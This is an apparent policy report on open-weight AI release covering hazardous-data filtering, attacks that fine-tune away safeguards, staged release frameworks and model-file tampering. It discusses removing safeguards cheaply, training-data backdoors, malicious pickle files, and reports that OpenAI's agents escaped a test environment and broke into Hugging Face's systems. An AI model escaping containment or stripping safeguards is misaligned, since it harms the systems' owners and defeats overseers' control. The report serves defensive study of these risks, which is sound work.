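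To test the models, the team asked questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. So the team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. They showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

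The team then ran the most important tests for open weights, which involved fine-tuning the filtered models. It first tried to teach them the missing biology with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. The filter withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards that developers add after training. The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not change the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. A firm like the one that adapted Tamarack to tenancy law would therefore be unlikely to bring the dangerous knowledge back by accident.

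A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models answered well. An attacker could supply dangerous text by connecting a filtered model to a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, since the attacker could use the search engine without it. Their test can't settle this, because they chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand. It shows that the models can find an answer on a page, but not whether a filtered model could guide a novice through a difficult paper, which would be more worrying.

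### How well filtering holds up

Later work has confirmed that filtering works and clarified its limits. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the model could still learn from the rest of a useful page that contained one hazardous paragraph. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show truly dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

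Rathi and Radford found that token filtering damaged a model's knowledge of biology less than document filtering did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which addresses a common worry that a model needs to understand a topic to refuse questions about it.

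Maiwald and colleagues found less encouraging results. They trained protein language models, which predict the missing parts of a protein much as a chatbot predicts words, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at viral tasks and barely affected other tasks, and the effect again grew with size. But the loss varied greatly between virus families. When the largest model predicted the effects of mutations, filtering mostly damaged its predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. A regulator who asked only whether the developer had removed viral data would not learn which viruses the model could still make predictions about.

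The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins and restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100.

This is compatible with what O'Brien and colleagues found. Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is far more than the few hundred that defeat most other safeguards, but it is still cheap on a model of that size. Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost rises with model size, so it would be much higher for a model with trillions of parameters. Their estimate for *Deep Ignorance* also assumes that the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model, which are the main obstacles for small models.

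Filtering therefore protects a model better if the filtered material is also hard to obtain. But a developer who publishes the examples used to build a filter, so that outsiders can check it, also gives attackers a ready-made training set. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, used the same WMDP-Bio documents to build their blocklist and to attack their models. Letting only registered researchers see the examples seems a reasonable compromise, although one of them could leak a copy.

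Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives figures for one existing filter that caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it removed was hazardous. The developer lost over 8% of the training data. A looser filter would keep more harmless data but also let more hazardous text through.

### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model because of a bad filter is extremely expensive, so developers would much rather repair the finished model. They can train it to refuse dangerous questions, or use "unlearning" methods that try to suppress the knowledge itself. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with a leading method called circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the network so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity.

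Before anyone tampered with the models, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. But further training on even the harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid its effect. The usual explanation is that methods like circuit breaking hide knowledge but leave most of it in the weights, so a little further training uncovers it, whereas a model that never learned something has to be taught it from the beginning.

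Circuit breaking has one advantage over filtering. Models treated with it resisted answering even when they were given an abstract that contained the answer. Combining the two methods gave the best protection across most of the attacks, so a developer has good reason to use both. But no combination stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. They used another model to rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects that even false biology helped the models recognise what a correct answer looks like.

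Other researchers intervene while the model is learning. One approach steers hazardous knowledge into a chosen part of the network, which the developer deletes before release. This tolerates poor labelling better than filtering does. In experiments described in *Beyond Data Filtering*, it still worked when the developers had identified only half of the harmful examples. The method can also produce two versions of a model, a complete one for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. *DETER* (2026) instead tests using the hazardous data during training to make the model resist learning that subject later.

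None of these methods can make a safeguard permanent. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Tamper resistance therefore only makes safeguards harder to remove, and a developer who describes a model as "tamper-resistant" should say how many steps, how much data and how much money the testers used in trying to break it.

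Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. Several concern training data:

- Researchers don't know which dangers filtering can prevent. It seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss proved ineffective in the company's own tests.
- They don't know how to filter well across many languages, or across images and video, or whether larger models need stricter filters because they learn more from each example.
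- They can't predict when a model will work out something dangerous from harmless documents that passed the filter.

The other problems concern training methods that resist tampering, realistic tests of tampering, staged releases, and ways to trace models after publication. Casper and colleagues also complain that developers often don't report how much data they filtered or how much computing power the filtering used. A rule could require developers to report both numbers, which would take them almost no effort.

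They also doubt whether filtering can separate closely related skills, such as attacking and defending a computer system. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 provides some evidence on this.

### Filtering hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among some of the exercises it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Moonshot removed both from the training of the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

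The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test covers recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

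| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the new model's improvement over its predecessor, or 9.5 of 57.2 points. The cuts look more effective when measured by failure rate, because the released model fails 19% of the time, twice as often as the uncut model at 9.5%. That difference would matter little to an attacker who can try many targets.

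The cuts look more significant when K3.1 Pro is compared with the best open rival, DeepSeek's model. On Moonshot's figures, the uncut model would have beaten DeepSeek's by about 5 points, and the released one trails it by about 5. By that measure, the cuts kept the release from adding to the hacking ability anyone could already download. But this reflects how strong open models had already become more than how safe K3.1 Pro is. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the version that matched Mythos 5 already had the cuts, although neither model completed the hardest simulated network.

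The effect may be small because hacking skill grows out of general coding ability. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with unexpected input, and keep testing until something works. A good programmer does all of this when fixing a bug. If that is right, no filter can remove much of the skill without making the model a worse programmer, and developers would be reluctant to accept that in a product they sell for coding.

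However, Moonshot's experiment can't confirm this, because Moonshot removed the security data late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained their models from scratch on filtered data. To find out how much hacking skill comes from coding alone, someone would have to do the same with a large coding model, which would cost far more than Moonshot's comparison. For now, the fairest conclusion is that removing security data late in training is a weak safeguard, and that filtering it from the start might work better.

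Even a weak filter hinders defenders, because a security team often needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real and deserves urgent repair. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the signatories of an industry letter in August wrote that AI in general was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, but they also predicted more frequent and more complicated attacks.

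The filter may hinder defenders more than attackers. A hospital's two-person IT department will probably use the model as it comes, while a well-funded criminal group can fine-tune it on exploits and recover some of what the filter removed. But many unskilled attackers also use models as they come. The net effect depends on how much the filter weakens each side, which a single score for exploits doesn't measure. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same with-and-without comparison. The results would be more useful if developers also tested defensive work, such as finding flaws and writing correct repairs.

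### Announcing a finding without the method

Sometimes the dangerous resource is a discovery, and the people who made it have to decide how much to reveal. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

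According to the statement, defenders can move to the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rely on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They have restricted access to the findings and are not disclosing the affected algorithms, the methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

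Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers without putting anyone's data at risk. The December findings, however, concern cryptography that people rely on now. A patch can't fix a flaw in the mathematics, so every user of an affected algorithm has to replace it, which can take years.

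That is a strong reason to withhold the method, and naming the algorithm might show a skilled attacker where to look. But withholding the name also harms people who run affected systems. A bank with enough money can replace everything, but a small organisation that can afford to replace only one system this year doesn't know which to choose. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement leaves open whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. Outsiders also can't check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat.

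Partial disclosure also caused confusion. On 2 December, three days before the companies spoke, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. That same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Officials who withhold the details should at least agree on how serious the problem is, because people without those details can't judge that for themselves.

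The methods will probably not stay secret, since two companies found weaknesses independently and other laboratories have capable models too. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States also do such research. Withholding the methods allows time for the move to new standards, but the companies' statement sets no date for publication. A date, or a condition such as the replacement of the affected algorithms in major systems, would let other cryptographers plan to check the work and make it harder for the companies to withhold it indefinitely.

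Both companies are also strengthening their models' safeguards so that customers can't use the models to develop similar attacks. They can do this because the models run on their own servers. The developer of an open-weight model with the same ability would have to discover that ability before publishing the weights, because keeping the method secret would achieve little if anyone could download a model capable of rediscovering it.

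## Choosing a release channel

After testing a model and deciding what to leave out, a developer still has to choose how to release it. The options range from publishing the weights to keeping the model closed. In between, a developer can let only certain people use, study or download the model.

### From a hosted service to a free download

| Channel | What users can do | What control the developer keeps |
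|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, through an app or API | Send requests, and sometimes fine-tune the model on the developer's servers | Filters, logs, bans, repairs that reach everyone at once, and the option of closing the service |
| Supervised access for vetted researchers | Run experiments in a closed computing environment | Choice of researchers and experiments, and possession of the weights |
| Gated download | Run, study and modify the model privately after approval | Choice of recipients, but no control over a leaked copy |
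| Full weights | Run, study, modify and pass on the model without asking | Almost none over copies that people already have |

Hosted access is the easiest to reverse, but users give up the privacy and independence of running a model themselves. For models that are too risky for general release, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests sandboxes, where researchers can work with a model without getting its weights, and downloads for credentialed researchers only. Biomedical repositories such as dbGaP and UK Biobank already restrict sensitive data to approved users who must meet security standards.

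A gated download keeps most of the scientific value of full weights, but if one approved user leaks the file, it becomes a full release. Özcan and colleagues also point out that restricted access needs continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure. Uploading a file to Hugging Face costs very little, so a small laboratory may choose full release because it can't afford anything else.

Staged release uses several channels in a planned order. Tamarack's developer might give the model to vetted testers for a month, offer it as a hosted service for three months, and then publish the weights. Each stage should produce evidence for the next decision, such as reports of successful attacks on the safeguards. If the developer intends to publish on a fixed date whatever the testers find, staging only delays the release. The developer can stop or reverse the release at any stage before it publishes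 the weights.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 is one of the most detailed attempts to match models to channels. It covers only open-weight models whose capabilities in risky fields approach or match the best available. Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment means where and how people run the model, including the purpose, the local rules and any oversight. A closed developer can control much of this through its API, while anyone can put a downloaded model to work in a hospital, a bank or a private project.
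- Threat source means who or what could cause harm. It includes malicious users, careless operators and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability means what the model can do without additional safeguards. For an open model, that calls for worst-case testing, with special attention to abilities that decide whether an attack is possible at all.
- Societal resilience means how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through cyber defences or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

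The environment, the threats and the capability together determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. Assessors are supposed to weigh all four together instead of setting a separate test for each.

The threshold therefore depends on the time and place as well as the model. A biological model might be acceptable in a country whose DNA suppliers check every order and unacceptable in one where they don't. But a published file reaches both countries on the same day, and Tse and colleagues don't say which country's resilience should set the threshold. A developer would expose the least prepared countries by using average resilience, but might never publish anything if the weakest country set the standard.

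The framework also sorts potential misusers into four tiers. Ordinary users don't modify the weights and rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model with public tools on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to those of the company that made the model.

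Tse and colleagues are most concerned with how these groups help one another, since ordinary users can download a copy that a professional team has already modified. With gated access, a developer can admit some groups and exclude others, whereas a full release is open to all of them at once.

Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the owner of a closed model can filter requests and ban misusers. They allow that the threshold for open models could rise later if outside researchers prove good at finding threats.

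The argument is sound, but a developer who applies it carelessly could count the same danger twice. In the earlier example, Tamarack scored 41 on hacking tasks as released and 63 after worst-case training. Suppose the limit for a closed model is 60. The developer could hold the model back because its modified score of 63 exceeds that limit, or because its released score of 41 exceeds a lower limit of 40. Comparing 63 with 40 would count the missing safeguards twice. It would still make sense to lower the limit somewhat for the modified score, because more people can reach an open model and nobody can ban them. Tse and colleagues state the lower limit in terms of the model as released but tell developers to assess capability after fine-tuning, and they don't say how far to lower the limit.

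After the analysis, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation, basic safety practices and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take protective measures | Stage the release, restrict access to vetted researchers or approved uses, or offer only an API while evaluating whether to publish the weights |
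| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a "red line" in a field such as biology or hacking | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply, because most of the measures that make its risk tolerable stop working once the weights are public. Three months of gated access don't make a model safe to release openly, so before the final stage it should have to qualify for the green zone, either because testing showed that the risk was smaller than the developer feared or because defences had improved. Tse and colleagues don't spell out this step, but they do tell developers to test again whenever the training, tools or release mode changes. That would at least prevent a company from relying on tests of its hosted service when it publishes the weights.

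### Problems with the framework

The framework has no numerical cut-offs for the zones, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones, and a developer who wants to publish can probably interpret the framework to permit it. There is a reasonable case for omitting cut-offs, since a score that signals danger on this year's benchmark may mean little on the next one. A developer could still reduce the problem by committing to cut-offs before testing, as with the baseline.

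The developer also classifies its own model, and Z.AI sells the kind of model that the framework covers. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that shares in the Hong Kong-listed company fell nearly 4% on the day it launched GLM-5.3. Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, called its commercial footing "completely unsustainable". Such a company would find it hard to put its own flagship model in the red zone. But a staged release can also be profitable, because customers have to pay for the hosted service while the weights are unavailable. An outside audit would help in either case, but Tse and colleagues reserve audits and their other most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

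They also deliberately leave out systemic risks and loss-of-control risks, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and cannot be stopped. They say no substantial evidence shows that open release makes these risks worse than closed release does, and they promise to add them if such evidence appears. The omission is only partial, because the framework's red lines, borrowed from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, cover loss of control. A model could therefore land in the red zone for loss of control, but its developer would get no advice on how open release affects that risk.

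The stated reason is fairly weak. Developers can't see what happens to downloaded models, as Tse and colleagues themselves stress, so evidence would be slow to appear even if the risk were serious. Open release could plausibly make things worse, since nobody can shut down every copy of a published model the way a company can shut down its own servers.

Developers can lose control of an AI model even if they don't release its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Open weights also let more researchers look for the causes of such behaviour. It isn't clear whether open weights raise or lower the risk of losing control overall, but a framework for irreversible decisions should probably cover that risk in the meantime.

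### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release. They report that Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Other accounts describe a less orderly release.

Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, on the same base model. Z.AI writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The model's score on ExploitBench, which tests browser exploits, more than doubled to 54.4%. According to Axios, Z.AI had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so only the size of the increase can have been a surprise.

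Outside specialists had worked with GLM-5.3 by its launch on 14 August 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six Chinese security firms and laboratories, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. It reports that their trials found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, although Axios credits a similar total to Z.AI's GLM models in general. These trials showed how well the technology could find flaws in other people's software, but they provide little evidence of whether GLM-5.3's safeguards would stop an attacker.

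Access at launch also seems to have been wider than Tse and colleagues suggest. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.AI planned to share the model first with a select group of partners. But the research firm SemiAnalysis lists the API, Z.AI's Coding Plan and its ZCode programming tool as the initial access routes, and the Coding Plan costs as little as $18 a month. Both accounts could be right if the vetted and commercial stages overlapped, so that paying customers got a version with safeguards while verified users could also use the most sensitive cyber functions, which Z.AI reserved for a "trusted access" programme.

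The weights followed 11 to 14 days later. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, dates Z.AI's announcement of the weights to the evening of 28 August. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the Italian technology firm noze, dates the files to 25 August.

Z.AI used the delay for what it called a comprehensive safety assessment and work on the safeguards. Baptista and Chen describe systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training that teaches the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run alongside the model, so anyone with the weights can leave them out. Only the trained refusals come with the download, and fine-tuning can remove them. Z.AI acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the published model.

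Nothing Z.AI published with the weights shows that the safety assessment changed the model. The *GLM-5.3* card describes the benchmark settings in detail but gives no results from the assessment. Its hacking scores match those the company announced at launch, so there is no sign that Z.AI reduced the model's skills before releasing the weights, although it may have strengthened the refusals. The weights also came out on time or slightly early.

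GLM-5.2 has the standard MIT licence, which permits almost any use. GLM-5.3's licence also requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering the model to others as a hosted service. As noze points out, Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The requirement might improve security at a few large cloud companies, but an attacker with a downloaded copy can ignore it. It also gives Z.AI some power over potential competitors.

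Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for less than 22 days, the time CAISI took after the release of GLM-5.2 to complete its assessment of that model. The delay was also brief compared with the four to seven months by which AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking, so it gave defenders little extra time. By 2 September, people had downloaded the main model 94,403 times from Hugging Face, and one set of compressed versions another 74,544 times.

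Z.AI had already published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while holding back those of the main model. A delay protects less if a smaller model with some of the same capabilities is already public, so a release policy should list the versions it covers.

Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's launch-day post for their account of the release, but that post could only describe what the company intended to do next. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. That may well be true, but Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, and Wagner gave feedback on it. Z.AI would have to publish what the assessors tried, what they found and what result would have made the company wait longer for others to learn from the example.

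### Other release policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen lasting restrictions instead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with nearly the best cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, but the warning may still be right. The article suggests that the alarm may be excessive, because Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in the British and American tests. Those results offer limited reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in Z.AI's own tests.

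Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue that developers should open a model only if they can provide credible evidence that its risks can be controlled, and should match its degree of openness to the safety they have demonstrated. Most systems could remain fully open. Models that exceed the safety thresholds but offer clear scientific benefits would go to credentialed researchers, and some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

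Their scheme deals better with conflicts of interest than the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework does, because government safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They recommend the safety case as one way to organise the evidence. This is a structured argument that connects precise claims about a system's safety to the support for them. But they don't give numerical thresholds either, and they admit that the institutes have different priorities, so a developer might get different answers in London and Singapore.

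Tse and colleagues cite Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) among their sources for the view that opening access gradually lets developers and defenders monitor uptake at each step. They also say Meta acknowledges in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped. If both points are right, a developer should gather most of its evidence during the hosted and gated stages, because it will learn much less after publishing the weights.

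A written policy is also of limited use if outsiders can't see how a company applied it. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its safety framework, and that the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

Even a strict policy binds only the company that adopts it. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may not have been as dangerous as Opus 4. But if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model, one company's restraint achieves much less.

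### Who has to wait

In a staged release, someone chooses who gets access first. The partners that ChinaTechNews names for GLM-5.3 were universities and security specialists in China. Hospital IT departments and volunteers who maintain widely used programs are unlikely to be on such a list, though both may need early access more. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI made a similar complaint about Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, arguing that advanced cyber defence tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not controlled by a few closed providers.

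Restrictions can be especially harmful in an emergency. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its systems by OpenAI's agents because guardrails prevented leading American models from helping, Axios reports. The weights were already public, so Hugging Face didn't need anyone's approval. If the model had still been in a vetted stage, the company might have had to apply for access during the attack.

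One argument against immediate release is that it helps attackers as soon as it helps defenders, and attackers can usually act faster. Someone who finds a flaw can exploit it at once, while a defender has to write a fix and wait for users to install it. Giving well-connected testers early access can therefore protect everyone else, if the testers look for flaws in widely used software and report them. Small teams can also benefit from a model without having the weights. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, it offered to have a GLM model scan open-source maintainers' code for bugs.

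This reply is convincing only if testers use the time to get flaws repaired, and it doesn't help a defender who needs to run or adapt the model privately. Under a fairer scheme, the developer would publish the criteria for early access, reserve places for small maintainers and public services, and approve emergency requests within hours. The developer could also base the length of the delay on repairs instead of a fixed period. Z.AI reported more than 1,000 flaws that it rated critical or high. Waiting until maintainers had fixed most of them would probably have taken longer than two weeks, but the delay would have had a clear purpose, and outsiders could have checked whether it had worked.

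## Protecting shared model files and code from tampering

People who download a model through any channel have to trust that the files are what the developer published and are safe to open. An attacker can hide malware in the files even when the model itself is harmless. Protection against tampering is therefore for the model's users, while misuse testing and staged release protect other people from those users.

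### How attackers reach a model's users

The most direct way to tamper with a shared model is to put a program inside its file. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions that the computer follows to rebuild the model. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or take control of the machine, and the computer runs them as soon as the user loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

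Some repositories also include custom Python code, because standard software can't yet run the model's design. To load such a model, users have to turn on a setting that lets this code run on their own machines. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined around 45,000 such repositories on five hosting platforms. It also reviewed more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what the setting allows.

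Attackers can also poison a model by planting examples in its training data or altering its weights. A poisoned model may behave normally until a particular phrase in the input triggers hidden behaviour, which researchers call a backdoor.

Some attackers upload their own files under a trustworthy-looking name. The security site infosecge describes a fake repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter and advises anyone who ran its files to reinstall their operating system and change their passwords. Other attackers hide malicious code in a library that people need to run models, so a single attack can reach the users of many models.

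An attacker with stolen credentials can replace a file on the publisher's genuine page. Credentials are sometimes publicly visible. OpenAI's technical report on an incident in July 2026 (described below) records that a public dataset on Hugging Face contained 14 valid access tokens, each of which let its holder change files.

### How common risky files are

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Repositories that offered only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

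The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the older study included repositories of every age and identified formats by file extension alone. Together they suggest that new projects are moving away from pickle while many older files remain in use. The most popular pickle-based model among the newer repositories, published by OpenAI, still had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

Using pickle is a risk, but most pickle files are harmless. Confirmed malware seems to be rare in popular repositories, although attackers may prefer less visible ones. Kellas and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face rose fivefold in a year.

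Warnings don't always stop people from using a suspect model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched other people's code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project. More than 5,000 code repositories referred to flagged models, and more than 1,200 applications hosted on Hugging Face also used them.

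One flagged model, a small text sentiment classifier, had over 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 code repositories, and other developers had fine-tuned 24 new models from it. Some of the flagged models are probably harmless, since the study relied on the database's labels. But Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in how developers loaded these models, and found none in which the code checked where the model had come from.

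### Safer formats and malware scanners

The simplest defence against code in a model file is a format that does not allow code. Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 for this purpose. A safetensors file holds the model's weights and a description of how to arrange them. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits support the format's reputation as secure.

A repository that uses safetensors can still be unsafe. The model's weights may contain a backdoor, and the repository may include Python code that runs when the user loads the model. Repositories also often keep an old pickle copy next to the safetensors file, so users have to check that their software opens the safetensors one.

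People who need a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which allows only instructions on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used software library for building models, has had its restricted loader on by default since late 2024. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model this loader would reject. The maintainers of flair, a library for processing language, turned the protection off so that their models would load. PickleBall, which creates a separate approved list for each library, stopped every malicious model in its creators' tests but rejected about a fifth of the harmless ones.

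Malware scanners examine a file without opening it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face scans for malware, suspicious pickle instructions and leaked secrets, and also shows results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog.

Scanners raise many false alarms. Of the 8,859 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample that had scan results, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 (about a third) "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers classed all 21 "unsafe" files as benign. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses for pickle, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign files in their test. The rate for ordinary files may differ, because the test used the 21 "unsafe" files and others that had no scan result. Users who see this many warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

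A clean scan doesn't prove a file is safe either. Qin and colleagues tried three existing scanners on a group of known attacks, and none could read the files. One scanner also missed every example of a new attack the team discovered. Their own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in a larger test and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but the team also built the test, and attackers will now look for something it doesn't cover.

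### Signatures, provenance and bills of materials

Model signing lets a user check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. *Sentry* (2025) describes how it works. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one byte of the file changes, then signs the hash cryptographically. With Sigstore, a widely used signing system, publishers log in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receive a short-lived certificate, so they have no permanent secret key to lose. Sigstore records each signature in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make.

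A valid signature shows where a file came from, but not whether a backdoor was trained into the weights, because a developer may unknowingly sign a poisoned model. An attacker who takes over the publisher's login can also produce a valid signature. A signature protects only the files it covers, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings that affect how the model behaves. Signing the whole release protects those files too.

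Signatures don't carry over to derivative models. When the firm in the earlier example fine-tunes Tamarack for tenancy law, it changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. The firm has to sign its own version, and the housing charity can then confirm only that the firm published it. Publishers should watch for changes in signature standards, because Anthropic and OpenAI have found cryptographic weaknesses.

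Users can get some protection without a signature by recording a file's hash and rejecting any file that doesn't match it, a practice called digest pinning. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, explains that pinning detects corrupted downloads and replaced files. A signature gives more protection because it works even if an attacker controls both the storage site and the hash displayed beside the file. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate check afterwards.

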